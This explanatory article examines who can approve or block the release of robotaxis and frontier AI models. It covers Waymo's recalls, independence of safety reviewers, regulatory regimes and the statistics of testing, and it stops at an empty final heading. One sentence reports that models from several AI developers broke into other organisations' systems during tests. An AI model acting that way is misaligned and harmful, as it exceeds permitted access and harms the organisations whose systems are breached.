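# Limits of outside regulators and assessors in approving the release of autonomous systems

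## What is a release gate, and what would an iron-clad approval be?

A release gate is a decision point that a system must pass before its developer puts it into use or widens its use. Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, go through such gates, as do frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Nobody can test such a system in advance in every situation it will meet, so someone has to judge on incomplete evidence whether it is safe enough. The judge may be a regulator (a public authority with legal powers over the developer or its product), an outside assessor (a person or body outside the developer that examines the system or the developer's safety claims), or the developer's own staff. Engineers, companies and policy researchers disagree about whose approval deserves the most trust.

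### One software version and the people who could refuse it

In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from the state's freeways, as Chen (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The DMV acted because three Waymo cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a Highway Patrol car that was holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later Waymo filed two software recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault and was still working on the remedy. It had already recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis in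 June because their software did not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

The remedy will be a new software version, and someone has to decide that it is ready. Four parties could say no.

The product team builds the driving software and runs the service. Its engineers are usually the first to see a fault. They can hold a version back by not proposing it for release, but they also have a schedule to meet.

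An internal independent safety function is a unit inside the developer that judges safety and does not report to the people building or selling the product. Waymo has something close to this. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Waymo employees Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), describes a review with twelve criteria, ranging from cybersecurity to predicted collisions per million miles. Each evaluation method has an owner who writes a report on the candidate version. A steering committee of senior leaders turns the reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The company repeats the review for every safety-relevant software update, new territory and new vehicle platform, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

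Besides deciding whether to release a new version, the board usually sets the operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions in which the car may drive itself), the pace of the rollout, the fleet's maximum mileage and how that mileage is split between cities. For instance, it could approve the new version for surface streets but not freeways.

It is less clear whether the board meets the strict definition of an internal independent safety function. Favarò and colleagues describe all the tiers as cross-functional, with engineering and product divisions taking part alongside safety and legal. They reserve the word "independent" for a separate team, led by certified safety experts, that neither developed nor ran the methods Waymo's safety argument relies on. This team documents and pressure-tests the argument, but the board approves the release, so Waymo's most independent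 people do not hold that power.

A hired assessor is an outside assessor whom the developer pays. In a post on its independent audits, Waymo (2025) reported that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had examined how Waymo manages its safety argument. The auditors read policy documents, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme follows an industry best practice and an international standard. They could have withheld that confirmation, but they had no particular software version to approve or refuse.

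The refusal that made the news came from California's DMV, which stopped the freeway service only after the cars had already been driving on freeways. Regulators' legal power to refuse a release beforehand varies considerably between jurisdictions.

### Testing, assessment, audit and approval

People use the words testing, assessment, audit and approval loosely, which causes much confusion about what an outsider has vouched for. Testing means running the system on a public road, on a closed course or in simulation, and recording what it does. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the standard for the safety of car electronics better known as ISO 26262, formally defines assessment and audit. An assessment examines whether a characteristic of the product achieves the standard's objectives. An audit examines a process, as the company has implemented it, against the objectives of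 that process. Approval is the decision to release. The part of the standard on safety management has separate clauses for audit, assessment and release for production.

A test of the closed-lane remedy would run the new version through several thousand simulated lane closures. An assessor would judge whether the results and the design together show that the car handles closures acceptably. An auditor would check whether Waymo followed its own procedure for tracing and fixing the fault. The Safety Board would then approve the version for freeways or keep it off them.

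*Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (2020) divides the work among three parties. The applicant supplies the vehicle, the assessor tests it and advises, and the authority approves. The procedure makes the assessor independent of both the applicant and the authority. According to the paper, one party in the United States often acts as both applicant and assessor.

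Writers on AI use "audit" more broadly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices, based on deep access to non-public information. This definition covers most of what ISO would call assessment. An AI company that announces an "audit" may therefore have paid for a thorough examination or a limited one.

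### What makes a reviewer independent

ISO 26262 grades a reviewer's independence from I0 to I3, according to how far the reviewer is from the author of the work within the organisation. At I0 and I1 the reviewer is a different person from the author. At I2 the reviewer comes from outside the author's team, and at I3 from outside the author's department.

Philip Koopman, an engineer and a principal contributor to UL 4600 (described below, and designed to work alongside ISO 26262), thinks distance alone is not enough to judge a reviewer's independence. *Independence and Safety* (2025) argues that the grades rest on two assumptions that can fail. The first is that the company will appoint a competent reviewer. A board that knows operations and general system safety, but has only a shallow grasp of machine learning, can sit in another department and still miss important problems because it may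 not find the flaws in what the specialists tell it. The second assumption is that nothing else pressures the reviewer. Someone with a few million dollars in stock options that become worthless if the launch slips has a reason to approve it, whatever their department. And if the chief executive needs an on-time launch to unlock the next round of funding, every department reports to someone under the same pressure.

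Koopman's own definition requires reviewers to be technically competent to perform the review and to have "no substantive incentives to stating a particular outcome" beyond the duty to use sound professional judgement. The second requirement is demanding because few people who earn a living from safety reviews are wholly indifferent to the result, so much depends on which incentives count as "substantive". A hired assessor who hopes for repeat business could fail this requirement as easily as an employee with shares. The definition does not specify whether the reviewer works inside or outside the company.

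UL 4600, a standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, turns some of this into requirements. As Koopman summarises them, reviewers must disclose potential conflicts of interest and the basis for their claimed competence. They must have taken no part in the engineering, and their management chain must be sufficiently separate from the design team's. A consultancy can help a company prepare for an assessment or carry the assessment out, but it loses its independence if the same team does both. For life-critical systems, an external organisation accredited for evaluating assessors must also vouch for the assessor's independence.

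None of this obliges a company to use an outside assessor. According to *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)*, the second edition requires an independent organisation to examine the form and technical substance of the safety argument, but that organisation may be an arm's-length part of the same company. An internal assessor could therefore be externally accredited, an arrangement that distinguishes being independent from being outside the company more clearly than the ISO grades do.

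An assessor's independence also matters little if management may ignore the assessment. Koopman asks whether a negative assessment is a veto, a list of repairs the company must make before launch, or advice that executives routinely set aside.

### Residual risk, safety cases and iron-clad approval

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* treats it as an important metric for the authority that lets a vehicle onto the road. The 2025 paper builds the estimate from three factors for each traffic scenario: how often the car meets it, how likely a crash then is, and how bad the crash would be. Written as a sum over all scenarios $s$ in the operational design domain:

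$$R = \sum_s E_s \times P_s \times C_s$$

Here $E_s$ is exposure to scenario $s$, $P_s$ the probability of a crash in that scenario and $C_s$ the consequences of the crash. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robotaxi meets a closed freeway lane once in 10,000 miles and crashes in one of every 10,000 such encounters. That makes one crash per 100 million miles. If one crash in ten injures someone seriously, the scenario adds one serious injury per billion miles. A company that caps its fleet at a tenth of the planned mileage cuts the expected number of injuries to a tenth but doesn't change the risk per mile.

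Favarò and colleagues write that risks from many different sources cannot currently be combined into a fully quantitative total, so Waymo's reviewers weigh their twelve criteria together by qualitative judgement. How much risk to accept is also a matter of judgement. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* finds that both the UN's Regulation 157 and the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. A system can therefore count as safe under either rule while still carrying some risk. The 2025 review notes that both rules take human driving as the baseline.

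A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and assume the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. Usually the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. In their sketch for an AI model, the objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills a thousand people or more below one in ten million per year. Once the model's capabilities grow past an agreed buffer, they are outside the case's scope and the developer must write a new case. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective, and that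 critics see them as a source of false assurance.

An iron-clad approval leaves so little doubt that others can rely on it without checking for themselves. This confidence is separate from the amount of risk. If an authority were almost certain that a robotaxi causes no more than one death per 100 million miles, its approval would be iron-clad even though people would still die. Nobody should rely on an estimate of one death per billion miles, a rate ten times lower, if the evidence for it is thin.

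Regulators of older technologies do not promise certainty. In a document on digital systems in new reactor applications, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says that claims of complete certainty about such complex systems are not credible. It looks for reasoning that shows the remaining uncertainties will not harm safety. Failing that, it looks for separate defences that do not depend on complex software.

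Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of AI developers, each giving more confidence than the one below. They place the best current practice at level one and judge levels three and four not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At level four, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues add that changes to the system may make a correct finding misleading within days or weeks. An approval that others can rely on therefore has to state its conditions and when it expires.

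### Three strengths of statement

Reviewers who endorse a release may be saying one of three quite different things.

When a system passes its tests, the testers can conclude only that they found no problem. How much that conclusion is worth depends on what they tried, how hard they tried and what they had access to. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws in safety reasoning. For example, a thousand simulated lane closures completed without a problem are little evidence that a self-driving car can handle a closure marked in a way that nobody simulated.

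To state that "the developer's argument holds," a reviewer must examine the safety case, tracing each claim back to its evidence and looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. This statement covers more than a clean test result does, since the argument is supposed to address situations that nobody tested, but it relies on the developer's description of the system. The Frontier Model Forum points out that documents represent the intended design, and that without hands-on testing a reviewer may not see how the system performs under stress.

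"This is safe to release" adds a judgement that the residual risk is acceptable for a given version, in given places and at a given scale. Conforming to a standard does not establish that the risk is acceptable. Underwriters Laboratories explains that its standard UL 4600 sets neither pass/fail criteria for safety nor an acceptable level of risk. The 2024 paper *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* observes that, under UL 4600, whoever writes the safety case defines what "safe" means. A reviewer can therefore find the safety case's argument sound and still think the developer has accepted too much risk.

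TÜV SÜD's finding about Waymo doesn't establish the second statement or the third. It concerns how Waymo produces and maintains its argument, and a good procedure can still produce a bad argument. Regulators can also treat a weaker statement as a stronger one. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) proposes that regulators ask whether the applicant has passed a safety case audit by competent independent auditors. A regulator who relies on that answer says "safe to release" because an auditor said "the argument holds".

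### The argument for an internal gate

The case against relying on outside approval can be put in four steps.

1. A strong approval needs evidence about the system and the competence to judge that evidence.
2. Outsiders have less of both than the developer's own staff.
3. Outside approval is therefore weaker than the approval insiders could give.
4. An internal independent safety function is therefore the better gate.

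It is plausible that outsiders generally have less evidence and competence than developers, but there are exceptions. In a report, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have an interest in the matter, credits internal teams with deep knowledge of their systems. But it concedes that a developer may lack the necessary data or expertise in specialised or classified fields, such as biological weapons. The Forum presents outside assessment as a complement to internal checks.

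The weaknesses of outside approval make an internal gate the better choice only if insiders' greater knowledge outweighs their worse incentives. A gate stops a dangerous release only if the reviewers notice the danger, say so, and get their way. Suppose, with invented figures, that insiders would notice 90 per cent of dangerous versions but, under pressure from colleagues and deadlines, would block only half of those. They would stop 45 per cent. Outsiders who noticed 60 per cent and blocked 90 per cent of those would stop 54 per cent. Other figures would reverse the result. Brundage and colleagues doubt that insiders' knowledge outweighs their incentives, saying outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries.

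An iron-clad approval must be well founded, and other people must also be able to rely on it. Waymo's Safety Board may know far more about the closed-lane remedy than anyone at the DMV, but neither the DMV nor a driver in the next lane can tell from the board's approval alone whether the board was careful or in a hurry. The four steps also treat the gates as alternatives, though a developer or a legislature can use more than one. In testimony to a US House committee, Koopman (2023) called for combining regulatory oversight, independent assessment and access to the courts.

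## Who can stop a release today, and on what evidence?

Under US federal law, a robotaxi company can put new driving software on public roads without prior outside approval. California requires a permit, and the European Union requires type approval, meaning an authority must approve a vehicle design before it can be sold. None of these jurisdictions, nor the United Kingdom, requires advance approval for a new frontier AI model. The authorities also differ in what evidence they can see and what they can do after a release.

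### Automated vehicles

Under US federal self-certification, a manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no authority checks the claim beforehand. NHTSA writes the standards and can investigate and recall vehicles later, as The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes. None of the standards yet covers how well a computer drives. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to speed up work on the first standards that do. In July 2026, the government was still developing rules on how automated vehicles behave in traffic, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The law requires federal standards to be objective, which may be one difficulty.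 "No unreasonable risk", the test that California and the EU use, would probably be too open-ended to qualify.

Developers can also send NHTSA a voluntary safety self-assessment. The agency does not approve or comment on these documents, and companies have tended to submit high-level descriptions of their products, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

NHTSA approves some driverless vehicles in advance, for reasons that have little to do with how they drive. A vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals cannot meet some standards written for human drivers, so its maker needs an exemption. As Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) explains, the maker must show that the vehicle is as safe as one that complies and that the exemption is in the public interest. It may then sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two or three years. NHTSA must announce the application, take public comments and publish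 its decision, and it may attach conditions. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has obtained an exemption. A robotaxi with ordinary controls doesn't need one, even if its software drives worse. NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it has modernised its older standards. That would remove the only federal approval that any robotaxi now needs before release.

California's DMV has far more say before a release. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy. Each test phase requires at least 50,000 miles for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also prepare a safety case. Covington reports that the safety case must address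 at least 14 safety areas, and that the DMV will evaluate its substance and may use outside technical help.

It is less clear how much of the safety case the DMV receives. Covington writes that companies must submit the case itself, but according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the application needs a "comprehensive description" of it. A reviewer with only a description cannot trace each claim to its evidence, so what the DMV requires in practice will affect how much assurance of safety its permits provide.

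Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the company has done enough testing to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk of death or injury. Of the approvals in force in the United States, this permit comes closest to an official statement that a robotaxi is safe to release. But the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", so the DMV can refuse a permit on its own judgement, and a permit does not show how much risk the DMV accepted.

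After release, the DMV can revoke the permit or limit the fleet's size, location, speed or the weather it can operate in. Local emergency officials can order robotaxis out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. The rules allow targeted restrictions like the November ban on Waymo's freeway service.

A company needs a permit modification for any of seven kinds of change, which Covington describes as ranging from the level of automation to the days of operation. The company can presumably approve a software fix itself if the fix changes none of the seven. Waymo's closed-lane remedy is an exception only because the DMV has to lift the freeway ban before the cars can use the remedy on freeways.

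Congress could take away much of the states' power to stop a release. The SELF-DRIVE Act, still pending in May 2026, would bar states from restricting automated driving systems whose manufacturer has developed a safety case, according to Sidley. A state that reviewed a safety case and found it inadequate could then be unable to restrict the system, because the manufacturer had written one.

In the EU, a national authority approves the automated driving system under Regulation 2022/1426. According to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, these systems are too complex to assess with performance requirements and tests alone. Manufacturers must therefore also supply documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks throughout its lifetime. They must also run a safety management system, which is a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks. As first adopted, the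 regulation covered only vehicles made in small series. Under the EU's general type-approval law, authorities can withdraw an approval and require a recall if a vehicle turns out to be dangerous.

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted similar rules in June 2026, in two versions (Inside Global Tech, 2026). UN Regulation 185 is for the EU, Japan, South Korea and other places that use type approval, and it binds those that apply it. The parallel global technical regulation is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada may copy into their own law or ignore. Gardner (2026), of the law firm Shoosmiths, expects the rules to help enable deployment in the UK and elsewhere.

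Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that the rules would take effect in about a month, but under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries in the underlying agreement have six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

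Under both UN versions, the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and the authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case. One of the drafting group's chairs told delegates that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An approval under Regulation 185 will therefore mean mainly that the reviewer found the manufacturer's safety argument sound.

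Countries applying the regulation also recognise each other's approvals. A Japanese authority could accept a German approval without reading the safety case, though such reliance would be fully justified only if the approval were certain to be sound. Switzerland asked whether the draft's provisions on the competencies of approval authorities would also apply to authorities that only receive an approval. The British delegate replied that they apply only to the authority granting it. The other countries therefore depend on the care taken by whichever authority the manufacturer chose.

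Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires approval in advance too, but it isn't fully in operation. As of June 2025, the government planned to implement it fully in the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilots from spring 2026. The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. Ministers must publish safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. They can later suspend or withdraw the authorisation and fine the company. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give the authorities false safety information or, in certain circumstances, to withhold safety information, which gives the authorities some reason to trust evidence they cannot check.

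### Frontier AI models

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 concerns AI models with advanced hacking abilities. Federal agencies run a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Developers may then give the government early access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners (A&O Shearman, *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*). The order rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*. OpenAI soon said it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

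The testing framework that the order called for met its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. The tests cover only cybersecurity, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models, which anyone can download and run, would be exempt. The order also makes the government's access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so outsiders may never learn what the tests found.

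The government can still stop a model by other means. Gao (高, 2026) described two cases in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In mid-June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Later that month OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that companies cannot really refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in a model. Five Democratic senators asked the White House what standards it uses to evaluate models and questioned the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic.

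The EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to enforce rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Those who signed the accompanying code of practice must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time they release it. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to source code if necessary. It can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

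California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. The report must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but the law doesn't require developers to use any. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, says the law leaves companies to design their own risk management but gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. It describes the law's purpose as generating evidence for later policy, so SB 53 should be judged on that evidence rather than as an approval system.

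New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. From January 2027, developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and they face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York and Illinois laws may not last in their present form, because a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

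In Britain the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others before release under voluntary agreements, as the journalist Paul Sandle reported. Britain has not announced mandatory testing, but the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. He said the government would consider requiring tests if existing mechanisms failed to provide adequate safeguards, UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?* reports. Whether tests become mandatory therefore depends a lot on what he would count as failure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

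### The powers side by side

| Regime and status in December 2026 | Approval needed before release? | Who decides on release | Evidence the authority receives | Powers after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal self-certification (in force) | No, unless the vehicle needs an exemption from existing standards | The manufacturer; NHTSA for exemptions | None required on driving ability beforehand; crash reports afterwards | Investigate and recall |
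| California permits (in force, some provisions still phasing in) | Yes | DMV | Test mileage and a safety case, or a description of it | Restrict fleet size, place, speed or weather; revoke the permit |
| EU type approval (in force) | Yes | National approval authority | Test results, risk documentation, safety management system | Withdraw approval; require a recall |
| UN Regulation 185 (not in force before the end of January 2027) | Yes, where countries apply it | National approval authority | Safety case, audited safety management system, test results | Receive monitoring reports; withdraw approval |
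| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (full implementation planned for late 2027) | Yes | Transport secretary | Evidence that the vehicle drives itself safely and legally | Suspend or withdraw authorisation; fine |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 (framework complete but unpublished) | No | The developer | Up to 30 days' access to the model, if the developer agrees | None under the order; export controls exist separately |
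| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | No | The developer | Notification and incident reports; documents and model access on demand | Evaluate, restrict, withdraw or recall the model; fine |
| California SB 53 (in force) | No | The developer | Published risk framework and model reports; incident reports | Fine |
| New York RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | No | The developer | Published safety protocols; incident reports | Fine |
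| UK AISI testing (voluntary) | No | The developer | Access to models before release, by agreement | None |

### Bodies that test models but cannot block them

AISI and testers under the US framework can examine a model before the public gets it, but neither can block its release. If AISI finds a dangerous ability two weeks before a launch, it can warn the developer and ministers, but the developer decides whether to delay. AISI also needs the developer's cooperation to test the next model, which gives it a reason to avoid a public quarrel. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, concluded in July 2026 that AISI has world-class technical capacity but remains disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute wants a regulator that can compel access and set conditions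 for release.

Voluntary testing lets a government start without waiting for a law. AISI had already tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers may also be more open with a body that cannot punish them. But such testing can establish at most that the testers found no problem, and in the American case only that they found no problem with hacking.

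Export controls gave the US government a veto in June, but the government has not published the standard it applies. If a covered model goes on sale after its 30 days of government access, the public cannot tell whether the model did well on the tests, whether officials ran them, or whether officials had concerns and chose not to act.

### Bodies that can restrict a model but do not examine each one first

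The Commission can take a model off the European market, and NHTSA can recall a fleet of robotaxis, but neither has to examine a new version before its release. When they take no action, they may have examined the version and been satisfied, or they may not have examined it yet.

When an authority waits, its evidence for a restriction is also often harm that has already happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that a software fault injures one person per five million miles and the fleet drives two million miles a week. An authority that steps in after the third injury will on average do so seven or eight weeks after release, or later if it investigates first. A popular AI model may reach hundreds of millions of people in that time.

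Powers after release are useful even where someone has approved the product beforehand, because they let an authority act on evidence from real use. The DMV could bar Waymo from the freeways because it kept its powers after issuing the permit. The Commission's powers may also make developers more careful before release, since a company that expects an evaluation has a reason to run a thorough one itself.

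A restriction works only if someone can still withdraw the product. Waymo can update or ground its cars, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, but the developer of an open model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A check before release therefore matters more for open models than for closed ones of similar ability. The American framework nevertheless exempts open models.

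## How much testing would a near-certain approval need?

Testing is the easiest way for an outsider to gather evidence without trusting the developer. An assessor who has the car or the model can run it and count the failures. But when failures are rare and serious, near-certainty takes hundreds of millions of miles of testing for road deaths, and billions of hours for the failure rates that aviation authorities set. The developer's own testers would have to do just as much testing.

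### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails each trial with an unknown probability $p$, and the trials are independent of one another. A trial might be a mile of driving, an hour of flight or one task for an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own). The chance of $n$ trials in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who has seen such a run can rule out any $p$ that would have made it very unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5 per cent, the largest $p$ that the tester cannot rule out is given by

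$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The failure rate could therefore still be as high as 1 per cent after 300 clean trials, and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. Lowering this limit tenfold takes ten times as many trials.

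Statisticians call this a 95 per cent upper confidence bound. It means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. This is easily mistaken for a 95 per cent chance that the system is better than the bound.

A 5 per cent chance of passing a bad system is also rather high for a near-certain approval. If a developer submitted twenty versions, each with a failure rate exactly at the bound, there would be a 64 per cent chance of at least one passing. Cutting the 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the 3 in the formula to about 7, which more than doubles the testing. Failures during the test also lengthen it. At the 5 per cent level, one failure raises the 3 to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3.

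### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applies this formula to American roads, where there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars travelling day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the distance would be 634 million miles.

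Kalra and Paddock treat 275 million miles as a minimum, because real cars will have some fatal crashes. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. If the cars really are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. The human benchmark would change in the meantime, since the American road death rate fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013.

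Fleets have grown a lot since RAND did these calculations. If the almost 4,000 robotaxis in Waymo's June recall each drove 150 miles a day (an invented figure), they would cover 275 million miles in about fifteen months. A large company can now reach the mileage, but it does so by carrying passengers after release, too late to inform the first approval. Those miles can still help a regulator decide whether to let the fleet grow, which is one reason to approve such systems in stages.

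Testing works much better for less serious harms, because they happen more often. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. To show that they match the injury rate, RAND's hundred cars would have to drive 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, which would take two months. For the crash rate, they would have to drive 1.6 million miles without a reported crash, which would take one month.

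If a car drove the 50,000 miles California requires as a minimum for a test phase without a crash, its crash rate could still be one per 17,000 miles, about thirty times the human rate of reported crashes. The mileage requirement can expose a bad system, but most of the evidence that a car drives as safely as a person has to come from elsewhere in the application.

### Billions of hours

Aviation authorities ask that critical aircraft systems fail catastrophically less than once in $10^9$ hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this target is reasonable. A system that only just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

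Showing that a system meets the target would take about $3 \times 10^9$ failure-free hours, according to the formula. One copy of the system would have to run for some 340,000 years, or a thousand copies for 340 years each.

Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same result by a Bayesian method, in which the tester starts with some degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. If the tester starts with no opinion and watches a program run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it will survive another $t$ hours is

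$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

If a system runs for a thousand hours without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run for another thousand without failing. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the tester must first observe a billion hours without a failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli at NASA looked for ways to shorten testing. Their target was even stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or roughly one failure in ten billion hours. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average.

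One possible shortcut is to extrapolate. Programmers test a program and fix each bug they find, and a "reliability growth" model projects how the failure rate will continue to fall. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to bug records from six experimental programs. For the first program, the model projected that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of running time. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because the bugs that cause frequent failures are found first, leaving those that rarely cause any. In data from some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

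Another shortcut is to test faster than real time. This can work for a system that handles one input a day, because a computer can simulate years of use quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing such a system would take 1.3 years if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. But flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, and a self-driving car is much more like flight control in this respect.

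Computers have become far cheaper since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that testers can now simulate very extensive use. The main doubts then concern the simulator and the "test oracle", the procedure that decides whether each result was correct. They also reject a view others had attributed to them, that there is a fixed numerical limit to what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. A nuclear shutdown program may be only a few lines long, so its assessors can hope to show much more than a robotaxi's assessors can.

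Engineers have responded to these limits in two ways. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini discussed in 1993 set no numerical requirement for software errors and relied on good development practice, an approach they considered insufficient. Under British nuclear guidance of the time, designers were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. That encourages them to add separate safety systems so that no single program has to be almost perfect. About 30,000 trials without a failure, a realistic number to run, would support a claim of one failure in 10,000.

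### Three million runs of an AI agent

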